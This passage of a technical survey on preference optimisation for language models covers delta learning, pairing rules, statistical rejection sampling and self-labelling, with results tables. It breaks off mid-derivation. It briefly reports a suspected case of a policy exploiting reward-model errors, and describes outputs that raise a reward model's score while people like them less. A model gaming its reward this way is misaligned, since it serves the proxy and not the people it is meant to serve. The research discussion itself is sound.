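Sampling continuously may not improve on sampling once. In a small test on Danish tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that DPO on a fixed set of EuroLLM's answers gained about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of where it began. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues, however, both found that online training helped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors. They also used only 16 samples per prompt online, instead of 64, and they describe the result as suggestive.

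### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

When the answers come from other models, the pairs can be labeled without a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from a smaller model in the same family, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. This assumption matched GPT-4o's preference 80.5% of the time.

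The "delta" in delta learning is the difference in quality between the two answers, which under this hypothesis matters more than how good either answer is. Geng and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which scores about the same as Tülu on their 11 benchmarks, with answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average score from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, raised it to 63.0.

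It may seem odd that a model can improve by preferring answers no better than its own. SFT on such answers did fail to help, or made the model worse. DPO behaves differently because it does not imitate the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

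Only the ratio between the two distributions matters, and a small β exaggerates it. If an answer is twice as likely under the chosen model as under the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 its weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction. Geng and colleagues showed the effect by training Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected answer had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.

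Pan and colleagues nevertheless argue that a policy shouldn't be expected to do much better than the chosen answers it is trained on. In their clearest case, β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, so the formula returns exactly the chosen distribution. With the smaller β common in practice, the same formula allows the policy to do better than the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues' results fall in between. Better chosen answers helped up to about the level of the model being trained and made little difference after that. Gains also levelled off once GPT-4o rated the chosen answers about 0.55 points higher than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was then lowering the probability of rejected answers that were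 better than Tülu's own.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes delta learning at full scale. For the reasoning models, the developers used 200,000 prompts and labelled Qwen3 32B's answers as preferred and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. More SFT on the larger model's answers had made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7. For the non-reasoning models, they added pairs labelled by GPT-4.1. A development model's score rose from 51.9 to 57.6 with delta pairs alone, to 57.4 with GPT-labelled pairs alone, and to 60.4 with both.

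The weakness of the method follows from the same formula, because it exaggerates any difference between the two models, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easily style alone can reveal the label. If a fraction p_w of the chosen model's answers and p_l of the rejected model's have some feature, then guessing the label from that feature succeeds with probability

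1/2 + |p_w − p_l| / 2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the larger model's answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. On grade-school maths problems, a simple classifier based only on formatting perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers for one pair of models. When Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time.

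Curci and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different answers. Its original data, in which an LLM judge ranked answers from many models, raised its benchmark average by 4.8 points. Data from a single pair of models lowered the average by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs. To separate the effect of using more models from that of the judge, they also mixed answers from nine models without a judge. That helped three of the four models they tried, in one case raising the gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but it didn't match the judged data.

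This is hard to reconcile with the 5-point gain that Geng and colleagues got on a larger OLMo 2 model. The two groups used different generators and prompts, and either difference could matter. The non-reasoning version of the *Olmo 3* recipe is a reasonable hedge because it mixes delta pairs with judged ones. For chat prompts, it also discards pairs whose answers differ in length by more than 100 tokens.

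Sampling both answers from one model avoids the problem because, before the judge picks, both are equally likely to have any given feature. Style can then predict the label, making p_w and p_l differ, only if the judge favours some style or the better answers tend to share one.

### Which two answers to pair

Suppose the SFT model writes 20 summaries of the beach-date post and the reward model gives them these (invented) scores:

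7.4, 7.0, 6.9, 6.8, 6.7, 6.6, 6.5, 6.4, 6.3, 6.3, 6.2, 6.0, 5.9, 5.9, 5.8, 5.6, 5.5, 5.2, 4.0, 3.0.

The scores have a mean μ of 6.0 and a standard deviation σ of 1.0. The usual rule pairs the highest-scoring summary (7.4) with the lowest (3.0). *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent, instead pairs each of the top two with each of the bottom two, giving four pairs. A tournament like Zhao and colleagues' would produce 19 pairs, many of them between summaries of nearly equal quality.

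Pairing the best answer with the worst gives the judge the least chance of getting the order wrong, but results decline when too many answers are sampled per prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on such pairs, using UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.8% before training to 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but reached only 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

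To find out why, they picked answers by their position in the distribution of scores. With 400 samples and the highest-scoring answer always chosen, the results were:

| Position of the rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the answer at μ − 2σ, which in the example is the summary that scored 4.0. The table supports a looser rule, since rejected answers anywhere from the mean down to two standard deviations below it work about equally well. The very worst answer and answers close to the chosen one work less well. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected answers has little effect as long as the two distributions differ.

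Xiao and colleagues blame outliers for the poor results of using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. For large n, the lowest of n normally distributed scores lies around μ − σ√(2 ln n), so it becomes more extreme as n grows. They argue that the large gap in reward then saturates the loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model's scores don't appear in the DPO loss. The content of the outliers probably matters more. The summary that scored 3.0 might break off in mid-sentence or be in the wrong language, while the one that scored 4.0 reads well but leaves out the girl. A policy can quickly learn to tell a broken summary from a good one, and the pair then contributes very little gradient. The policy also rarely wrote broken summaries in the first place. The training losses are consistent with this, since best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest loss of the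 six datasets compared but still gave a worse model than the μ − 2σ pairs.

Estimating μ and σ takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues suggest a rule that avoids estimating them. The chosen answer is the best of all n, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. If the five in the example scored 6.3, 5.5, 6.9, 5.2 and 6.0, the rule would reject the summary that scored 5.2. They call this a proxy for μ − 2σ, but the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean. Going by the table, this difference should matter little. With this rule, three of their four models kept improving up to 200 samples, and the fourth got slightly worse after 100.

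*Olmo 3* reports that rejecting the worst answer raised its development model's average from 56.3 to 57.4. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the *Olmo 3* pipeline builds on UltraFeedback's and the worst of four answers is seldom an extreme outlier. The developers had the opposite problem, since most of their generators were so capable that chosen and rejected answers hardly differed.

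### How many samples, and how random

More samples make the chosen answer better, but with quickly diminishing returns. If the judge's scores are normally distributed, the best of 5 answers scores about 1.2σ above the mean on average, and the best of 200, which takes forty times as much sampling, about 2.7σ. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of samples from 8 to 64, the win rate rose from 86.2% to 86.4%. However, they trained on tournament pairs, most of which don't include the best answer, so their result may understate the benefit of a larger sample. Five to eight samples is a sensible default, and more are useful mainly with a pairing rule that keeps outliers out of the rejected answers.

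Sampling temperatures of 0.7 to 0.8 are typical. At much lower temperatures, the samples become so alike that the judge is choosing between near-copies. More samples contain random errors when the temperature is much higher, which gives the judge easy decisions about mistakes the model seldom makes in normal use.

### The judge as the limit

Sampled pairs cover answers the model gives, on as many prompts as the developer collects. But all their information about human preferences comes through the judge. Zhao and colleagues' judge agreed with held-out human labels 73% of the time. Since people agree with each other only about as often, much of the disagreement is noise in the labels, but some of it is the judge's error. Adding more pairs tends to average out random errors but not a consistent bias, which recurs in the new pairs.

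Zhao and colleagues' SFT model wrote summaries averaging 24 words, and further training raised the average to 38. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model 66% of the time, but the advantage mostly disappeared when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

Many of the papers that describe this approach as needing no human annotation use a reward model trained on human labels that someone else collected. Labels in one language can still help in others. Zhang and colleagues' reward model was trained only on English preferences, yet it helped EuroLLM improve on open-ended prompts in all seven languages. An LLM judge preferred the model's new answers to its old ones 54% to 58% of the time after adjusting for length. But if Danish readers prefer a less effusive tone than the English-speaking labellers did,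 finding that out requires asking Danish readers, not just sampling more Danish answers.

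## Choosing samples by statistical rejection sampling

Iterative DPO keeps its pairs close to the policy's current answers by sampling again after each round of training. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), a way to get answers like the optimal policy's before training that policy. RSO samples many answers from the SFT model and keeps each one with a probability that rises with its reward, so that the kept answers approximately follow the optimal policy's distribution.

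In work on language models, "rejection sampling" usually means sampling several answers, keeping those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tuning on them with the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert describes this as a very common method with no canonical implementation. RSO uses an older, more complex procedure from statistics that keeps some middling answers by design, and it trains on pairs of answers.

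### The case for sampling from the optimal policy

DPO estimates the optimal policy from preference data, and Liu and colleagues argue that the best data for this would be sampled from the optimal policy itself. Human-labelled pairs usually come from a mixture of older models, and the *SLiC-HF* procedure takes its pairs from the SFT model, so neither source matches the optimal policy. DPO can't produce better-matched pairs by itself, because the formula for the optimal policy contains the reward, and DPO has no reward model to supply it.

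Taken literally, Liu and colleagues' statement that the maximum likelihood estimator requires pairs from the optimal policy is too strong. The DPO loss measures how likely the labels are *given* the pairs, and the formula for that likelihood is the same wherever the answers came from, as they also acknowledge. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough policy, DPO would find the optimal policy from any source that gives every answer some chance of appearing. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this requirement as infinite data covering every prompt and answer.

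The source of the answers matters when data are limited, because a trained policy is most accurate on answers similar to those in its preference pairs. Sampling from the optimal policy concentrates the pairs on answers that the finished policy is likely to give. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of pairs, but it isn't statistically necessary, and only experiments can show how much it helps.

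### The acceptance rule

The optimal policy is hard to sample from even with a reward model. As in Shi and colleagues' two-token task, choosing each token would require averaging exp(r/β) over everything that could follow it. *QUEST* (2024), a paper on machine translation, handles this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from one translation, repeatedly proposes a replacement, and accepts or rejects it using the ratio of the two translations' probabilities under the target distribution. The normalizing sum Z(x) cancels in this ratio, but each step depends on the one before. Rejection sampling also avoids Z(x), and it can draw all its candidates at once.

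The derivation begins by dividing the optimal policy by the SFT model, which serves as the reference model:

π_r(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Let M be the largest value this ratio takes for any answer. The answer with the highest reward, r_max, attains it, so

M = exp(r_max/β) / Z(x).

Now draw an answer from the SFT model and accept it with probability

π_r(y | x) / [M · π_SFT(y | x)] = exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β).

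A developer draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepts the answer if u is below exp((r − r_max)/β). Z(x) has cancelled, so the developer can compute or estimate every term in the formula.

To see why the rule works, consider the chance of both drawing a particular answer and accepting it:

π_SFT(y | x) · π_r(y | x) / [M · π_SFT(y | x)] = π_r(y | x) / M.

The probability of drawing and accepting a given answer is its probability under the optimal policy multiplied by 1/M, which is the same for every answer. The accepted answers therefore follow the optimal policy exactly, and the procedure accepts a fraction 1/M of all draws.

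Liu and colleagues make two approximations. They use the highest reward among 64 samples because they can't know the highest among all possible answers, and they select without replacement. The procedure goes through the candidates, sets aside those it accepts, recalculates r_max from the rest, and repeats until it has eight. The Python code in the paper's 2024 conference version follows the derivation's rule, skipping a candidate whenever u is at least exp((r − r_max)/β). The best remaining candidate always has an acceptance probability of 1, so every pass accepts at least one.

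Because of these shortcuts, the kept answers follow the optimal policy only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, the eight kept answers are on average somewhat worse than eight independent draws, because the best one can appear only once. The procedure also selects only from answers the SFT model has written. If the model writes a very good kind of summary once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 has about a 6% chance of including one.

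The rewards come from a model that reads two answers and predicts the probability p that the first is better. To turn this into a score for a single answer, Liu and colleagues compare each candidate with the same baseline, a random sample from the SFT model, and set

r(x, y) = log[p / (1 − p)].

This is the Bradley–Terry formula solved for the reward, with the baseline's reward fixed at zero. If the model's comparisons were perfectly consistent with one another, a different baseline would shift every score by the same amount, which wouldn't affect acceptance because the rule uses only r − r_max. A real model's comparisons aren't perfectly consistent, so relying on a single baseline adds some noise.

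### What β does

Suppose the SFT model writes four summaries of the beach-date post, with rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0. At β = 0.5, the second summary's chance of acceptance is exp((1.5 − 2.0)/0.5) = e⁻¹, or 0.37. The full set for two values of β is:

| Reward | Probability of beating the baseline | Acceptance chance, β = 0.5 | Acceptance chance, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
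| 1.0 | 73% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.67 |

These are the acceptance probabilities on the first pass. If that pass keeps only the best summary and the developer wants two, r_max falls to 1.5 for the next pass. The algorithm will then accept the second summary if it reaches it before filling the quota, and the third summary's probability rises from 0.14 to 0.37.

As β grows, the chance of accepting each answer approaches 1, and the result is an ordinary sample from the SFT model. As β approaches zero, the procedure accepts only the highest-scoring remaining answer each time, so it keeps the top few, or does best-of-N if it keeps just one. Liu and colleagues treat β as a measure of how far to trust the reward model, and criticise best-of-N for trusting it without any regularization. This criticism is a little harsh, since the number of samples also limits how far best-of-N can move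 from the SFT model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that with a small N, the selected answers stay close to what the original model would write.

In theory, the acceptance rule and the DPO loss use the same β, but Liu and colleagues tune the two values separately, using 0.5 for sampling and 0.05 in the loss. A reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds between two answers by 2.7 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.05. The optimal policy under the loss is therefore much more extreme than the one the pairs come from, which weakens the claim that RSO samples from the policy DPO is estimating. Training stops well before the policy becomes that extreme, so the mismatch may be smaller in practice, but the settings are based more on experiment than on the derivation.

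### Human pairs, SFT samples and rejection samples

The main experiment trains a 770-million-parameter T5 model on preference pairs from three sources. The first is the human-labelled pairs themselves, which is plain DPO. For the second, the SFT model generates eight answers per prompt, which are split into four random pairs, and a reward model labels each pair. The third uses the same procedure, but with eight answers selected from 64 by rejection sampling. The reward model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on the same human labels that plain DPO uses. It agrees with held-out human labels 73% of the time on the Reddit summaries and 70% on the Anthropic helpfulness data.

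Liu and colleagues measured how often each policy's output beat a reference answer, which was the human-written summary for Reddit posts and the reply that the crowdworker chose for Anthropic dialogues. One set of win rates comes from the reward model itself. Another comes from an LLM judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, which compared each pair eight times, four of them with the order reversed. With DPO's loss, the results (%) were:

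| Source of pairs | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, LLM judge | HH, reward model | HH, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | 84.4 | 67.7 | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| SFT samples | 88.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 39.6 |
| Rejection samples | 92.4 | 71.9 | 86.9 | 41.0 |

RSO scores highest in every column, but its acceptance rule explains only part of the gain. On the Anthropic data, the win rate under the LLM judge rose by 17.0 points, with 15.6 from sampling from the SFT model and 1.4 from rejection sampling. On the Reddit summaries, rejection sampling contributed more than SFT sampling, 2.8 points compared with 1.3. The paper elsewhere gives a second figure, 68.5%, for what appears to be the same SFT-sample run on Reddit, so a difference of half a point means little.

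The extra gain from rejection is small but consistent. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two versions of *SLiC-HF*'s margin-based hinge loss, one using DPO's log-ratios and the other using only the policy's log-probabilities. Across all three losses and both datasets, rejection samples beat SFT samples by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

The comparison with human pairs is less controlled. The sampled versions used different answers and also had about five times as much training data, since four pairs for each of the 117,000 Reddit prompts makes about 468,000 pairs, and Liu and colleagues count 93,000 human comparisons. For every run, they also kept the checkpoint that the reward model scored highest. All three versions depend on the full set of human labels, so the results show how much more a developer can get from those labels, but not how many fewer would have been enough.

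The size of the gain on dialogues fits the coverage argument from the previous section. The Anthropic pairs come from other models, so they may rarely contain the faults of a small T5 model. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks for the fastest way to post a letter, and the policy trained on human pairs repeatedly tells them to ask the post office for a tracking number. A reward model that scores several of the policy's own answers can give lower scores to the repetitive ones. RSO's answer doesn't repeat itself, but it recommends First Class mail even though Express is faster, so the improvement is more in the writing than in the advice.

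Two further baselines show the value of keeping rejected answers. Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring sample, the usual meaning of rejection sampling, gave win rates of 53.8% on Reddit and 25.0% on the Anthropic data. Fine-tuning on every sample above a reward threshold gave 34.4% and 15.6%. Both methods used the same reward model, but neither trains the policy on examples of what to avoid.

Liu and colleagues also applied the Reddit labels to a different task, summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles. Plain DPO trained only on the Reddit pairs. For the versions with SFT samples and rejection samples, the reward model labelled the policy's summaries of news articles, which had no human labels. The LLM judge's win rates were 37.4% for plain DPO, 38.6% with SFT samples and 39.7% with rejection samples. With the hinge loss on DPO's log-ratios, the corresponding rates were 33.9%, 40.6% and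 42.2%. Swamy and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding more prompts of the same kind. These results suggest that labelling new kinds of prompt can help more, though how much depends heavily on the loss.

### What human raters preferred

Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the three policies' answers side by side. The crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 and picked the best. Three of them judged each example, and the majority choice counted. The percentages below don't add up to 100 because some examples had no winner.

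| Source of pairs | TL;DR, picked as best | TL;DR, quality | HH, picked as best | HH, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| SFT samples | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| Rejection samples | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

On the Reddit summaries, raters liked the SFT-sample policy least, choosing its summaries half as often as plain DPO's. Every automatic measure had ranked it above plain DPO, including a second reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on the same labels as a check. Its summaries also received the lowest quality ratings of the three. Losing first places to similar rejection-sample summaries could explain why raters chose them less often, but not why they rated them lower. The order was the same when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a hinge loss. Raters then chose the plain policy's summaries 21% of the time, the SFT-sample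 policy's 11% and the rejection-sample policy's 46%.

Training a policy on hundreds of thousands of sampled pairs labeled by a reward model can raise that model's score for the policy and still produce outputs that people like less. The LLM judge's 1.3-point gain for SFT samples on Reddit therefore shouldn't count as an improvement. The human ratings support rejection sampling more strongly than the automatic scores do, because raters preferred it by a wide margin on the task where SFT sampling failed.

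Rejection sampling also accounted for more of the gain on dialogues in the raters' scores than in the LLM judge's. The raters' average quality score rose by 0.17 with SFT samples and by another 0.16 with rejection sampling. With the hinge loss, the gains were 0.23 and 0.04, a split closer to the LLM judge's.

This was a small study, in which 47 raters completed a median of 16 tasks each. If the mean was similar, they produced about 750 ratings, enough for 250 examples with three raters each, or roughly 60 per combination of dataset and loss. A few very active raters could have made the total larger. The ratings were also not adjusted for length, which mattered in the human ratings of *SLiC-HF*.

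### Does the larger reward model explain the gain?

The reward model in these experiments has 14 times as many parameters as the policy. Plain DPO uses only the small network to learn from the labels, while the sampled versions also use the large one. Their advantage might come from the large model's greater skill with text, which the policy acquires through that model's labels, and have little to do with where the answers came from.

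Liu and colleagues tested a policy with 11 billion parameters, the same size as the reward model. The LLM judge's win rates (%) were:

| Source of pairs | TL;DR, 770M policy | TL;DR, 11B policy | HH, 770M policy | HH, 11B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | 67.7 | 85.0 | 24.0 | 52.8 |
| SFT samples | 69.0 | 85.7 | 39.6 | 66.8 |
| Rejection samples | 71.9 | 86.0 | 41.0 | 70.3 |

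On Reddit, RSO's advantage over plain DPO shrinks from 4.1 points with the small policy to 1.0 with the large one. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because a policy that already wins 85% of the time has less room to improve. Converting the win rates to odds adjusts for this, and RSO still raised the small policy's odds of winning by 22% but the large policy's by only 8%. The ceiling therefore isn't the whole explanation, and the larger reward model may well have mattered.

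The reward model's size can't have mattered much on the Anthropic data, where a reward model no bigger than the large policy, trained on the same labels, still produced a much better policy than training directly on the labels did. RSO raised the large policy's win rate by 17.5 points, and its odds of winning slightly more than doubled, as the small policy's did. (The paper reports the 17.5 points as a 33.1% improvement, relative to the starting rate of 52.8%.) Rejection also contributed more than before, 3.5 points instead of 1.4.

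The test leaves some doubt because it enlarges the policy instead of shrinking the reward model. A larger policy also starts from a better SFT model, which changes the samples. Holding the policy fixed and varying only the reward model would be a more direct test. Swamy and colleagues' results with small reward models make it less likely that RSO needs a reward model larger than its policy, at least for summaries.

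### Strictness, tournaments and cost

Liu and colleagues tried sampling with β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the Reddit data. The intermediate value of 0.5 gave the highest win rate. They take this as support for balancing the reward model's scores against closeness to the SFT model.

The poor result at β = 0 is more likely due to a lack of contrast between answers than to trusting the reward model too much. The test measured the win rate according to the reward model itself, so a policy that trusted it too much should have scored well, even if people rated its answers badly. At β = 0 the procedure keeps the top eight of 64 answers, which are probably much alike, and the policy learns little from a pair of similar answers. Xiao and colleagues' results also worsened when the rejected answer was close to the chosen one. A moderate β keeps some weaker answers for comparison.

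The next question is whether rejection sampling does anything that a tournament over the same 64 answers couldn't. Liu and colleagues compared random pairing, which uses each answer once, with a knockout tournament like *SLiC-HF*'s. These are the LLM judge's win rates on Reddit:

| Answers | Random pairs | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 8 SFT samples | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| 64 SFT samples | 68.8% | 71.1% |
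| 8 rejection samples, selected from 64 | 71.9% | 71.7% |

Sampling 64 answers without favouring the good ones hardly helped. A tournament over all 64 gave about three-quarters of the improvement that rejection sampling did, because winners reappear in later rounds and good answers therefore make up more of the data. Rejection sampling thus seems to work mainly by shifting the pairs toward better answers, which other selection rules can also do. Its practical advantage is that it needs fewer pairs, since it did slightly better with four per prompt than the tournament did with 63.

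Finding those four pairs takes 64 samples and 67 reward-model calls per prompt. For the Reddit data, that means sampling about 7.5 million summaries. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and labelling still took less than 10% of total training time. Each reward-model call produces only one token, and the pairs are sampled and labelled once, while training may pass over them several times.

### Later tests and successors

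RSO's authors used T5 models and compared against random pairs of SFT samples. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, provide a test closer to later practice. Their baseline already had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pair the best with the worst. They then added a modified form of rejection sampling. Because rewards vary much more on some prompts than on others, they replaced each reward with the answer's percentile rank P among all the samples for its prompt, expressed as a fraction, and accepted the answer with probability

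exp((P − 1)/τ),

where τ plays the part of β. The top answer always passes. With τ = 0.5, a middle-ranked answer passes 37% of the time, however widely the scores are spread. From the accepted answers, they again paired the best with the worst.

Adding rejection sampling raised win rates by 0.09 points, averaged over two LLM judges, with and without length control. When the loss also divided each log-ratio by the answer's length, adding rejection sampling lowered the average by 0.93 points. Neither result is clearly different from zero, since the benchmark's standard errors were about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates and 1.5 for raw ones. Zhao, Winata and colleagues had tuned τ on the benchmark results, which should have favoured rejection sampling, and they left the method out of their final recipe.

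This doesn't contradict the original findings, because the two experiments paired answers differently. When pairs are random, many chosen answers are mediocre, and rejection sampling improves them. Pairing the best of several answers with the worst already ensures a good chosen answer. Filtering then mostly removes bad candidates for the rejected side, which may reduce the contrast within each pair. There is little evidence that the acceptance rule helps a developer who already pairs the model's best and worst samples.

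Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, apply the rule to pairs instead of single answers. They accept a pair with reward gap Δ with probability

exp((Δ − Δ_max)/β),

where Δ_max is the largest gap among the candidate pairs. In the example with rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0, this rule at β = 0.5 always keeps the pair made of the best and worst summaries. RSO would give the worst summary only a 2% chance of surviving the first pass. The two methods share an equation but select for different things, since RSO favours pairs of good answers and *Ada-RS* favours contrast.

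Ge and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to make an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model skip its written reasoning when a shopping request was easy. They rewarded correct tool calls and subtracted a penalty for long reasoning, which was larger on prompts that the model usually got right. After DPO training on the filtered pairs, the model reasoned on every request and made the right tool call 63.8% of the time. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer increased accuracy to 89.2% and reduced reasoning to 6.1% of requests, so the filter clearly wasn't enough by itself. The rewards came from checking tool calls, so the experiment provides no evidence about human labels.

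*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) moves rejection sampling from training to the moment when the model answers a prompt. The method combines several policies and weights each answer by the lowest probability that any of them gives it, after an adjustment for the prompt. An answer that only one policy favours, perhaps because of an error in its training, therefore gets little weight. Sampling from this combination takes at most

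log(1/δ) / S

attempts, with a failure probability of δ, where S is the sum of the weights over all answers. At δ = 1%, that is about 9 attempts when S is 0.5 and about 460 when it is 0.01. The model is thus slowest on prompts for which the policies have no likely answer in common.

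## Letting the model label its own answers

Most of the methods described so far rely on a separate judge, usually a reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels. A developer with only 2,000 labels may not be able to train a useful judge, so several methods from 2024 and 2025 use self-labelling instead. They train the policy on a small seed set of labelled pairs, then have it judge which of its new answers is better, either through its implicit reward or by grading the answers in response to a written prompt.

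Self-labelling can't add information about what people prefer, since nobody looks at the new answers. Benchmark scores still rise, sometimes to twice their starting value or more. The gains must come from making fuller use of what the model already learned, but the training also reinforces the mistakes it learned.

### Labels from the implicit reward

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, start from a Mistral 7B SFT model and 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, which is 3.3% of the dataset (and the labels are GPT-4's, not people's). Their method, SPA, has five steps:

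1. Train the SFT model on the seed set with DPO.
2. Have the latest policy write two answers to each of a batch of new prompts.
3. Compute the implicit reward of both answers, always using the original SFT model as the reference, and mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen.
4. Train the latest policy on these pairs with DPO, now using a frozen copy of that policy as the reference. For the least confident tenth of the pairs, smooth the labels, so that the loss treats each label as 90% likely to be right instead of certain.
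5. Return to step 2 with fresh prompts.

Kim and colleagues ran three rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. These are the win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | Share of labels used | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DPO on the seed set | 3.3% | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| SPA | 3.3% | 15.4 | 21.1 |
| Zephyr 7B (DPO on the full dataset) | 100% | 11.8 | 10.0 |

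SPA beats Zephyr, which had 30 times as many labels, but SPA also trained mostly on its own answers, while Zephyr trained only on other models' answers. Training on its own answers often helps a model, no matter who labels them. The gap nearly disappears on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10. SPA scored 6.94 and Zephyr 6.87. DPO on the seed set alone had already raised the SFT model's score from 6.34 to 6.81.

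Sampling and labelling account for most of SPA's gain. Without the smoothing in step 4, the win rates were 14.4% and 19.9%, so smoothing added about one point to each. That is roughly the benchmark's standard error and less than the variation between seed sets. Across three random draws of 2,000 labels, the length-controlled win rate after two rounds ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%.

The number of seed labels matters more. The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates (%), with SPA after two rounds:

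| Seed labels | DPO on the seed set | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (about 500) | 7.9 / 5.5 | 10.4 / 11.3 |
| 1.7% (about 1,000) | 7.7 / 5.5 | 12.4 / 13.7 |
| 3.3% (2,000) | 9.0 / 7.7 | 16.2 / 19.9 |
| 10% (about 6,000) | 11.4 / 9.3 | 18.5 / 23.8 |

Doubling the seed set from 500 to 1,000 labels made no visible difference to the model trained on it, but it raised SPA's results by about two points. The extra labels evidently had an effect on the first model that was too weak to show in its answers, and the later rounds amplified it. In the last row, going from 2,000 labels to 6,000 still added more than two points, so self-labelling doesn't make human labels redundant.

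### Which judge, and compared with what

Kim and colleagues also compared ways of labelling the second round's pairs. All four runs started from the same first-round model, which had win rates of 10.6% and 11.9%, and none used smoothing.

| How the pairs get their labels | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, relative to the SFT model | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| Implicit reward, relative to the previous model | 13.7 | 17.7 |
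| PairRM, an outside reward model | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| The policy's own probability, with no reference | 12.8 | 12.4 |

PairRM learned from about 500,000 comparisons, 250 times the size of the seed set, yet training on its labels produced a weaker model. Kim and colleagues think that a fixed reward model loses accuracy as the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training data, while the implicit reward changes with the policy. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' finding that an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs gave larger gains. PairRM's training data may explain the disagreement, since more than a third of its comparisons were between summaries. Much of the difference in the table is in the raw win rate. When the benchmark controlled for length, the policy trained on PairRM's labels was almost level with the policy in the second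 row.

The last row shows why the reference model matters. A policy assigns a high probability to any answer written in common words and familiar phrases. Dividing by the SFT model's probability removes most of this effect, so the ratio mainly reflects what preference training changed.

### How the margin grows without new labels

A short calculation, which goes beyond what Kim and colleagues derive, shows what the rounds do. Call the policy after seed training π₀ and the policy after round t π_t. For two answers to one prompt, define the total implicit-reward margin as

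M_t = β log[π_t(y₁ | x) / π_SFT(y₁ | x)] − β log[π_t(y₂ | x) / π_SFT(y₂ | x)].

Suppose that each self-label is soft, meaning that it records the predicted probability instead of a verdict. In round t, the label for "y₁ is better" is then σ(M_{t−1}). DPO now trains π_t with π_{t−1} as its reference, so the log-ratios in the loss measure only the change during this round, and the model's prediction is σ(M_t − M_{t−1}). The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label:

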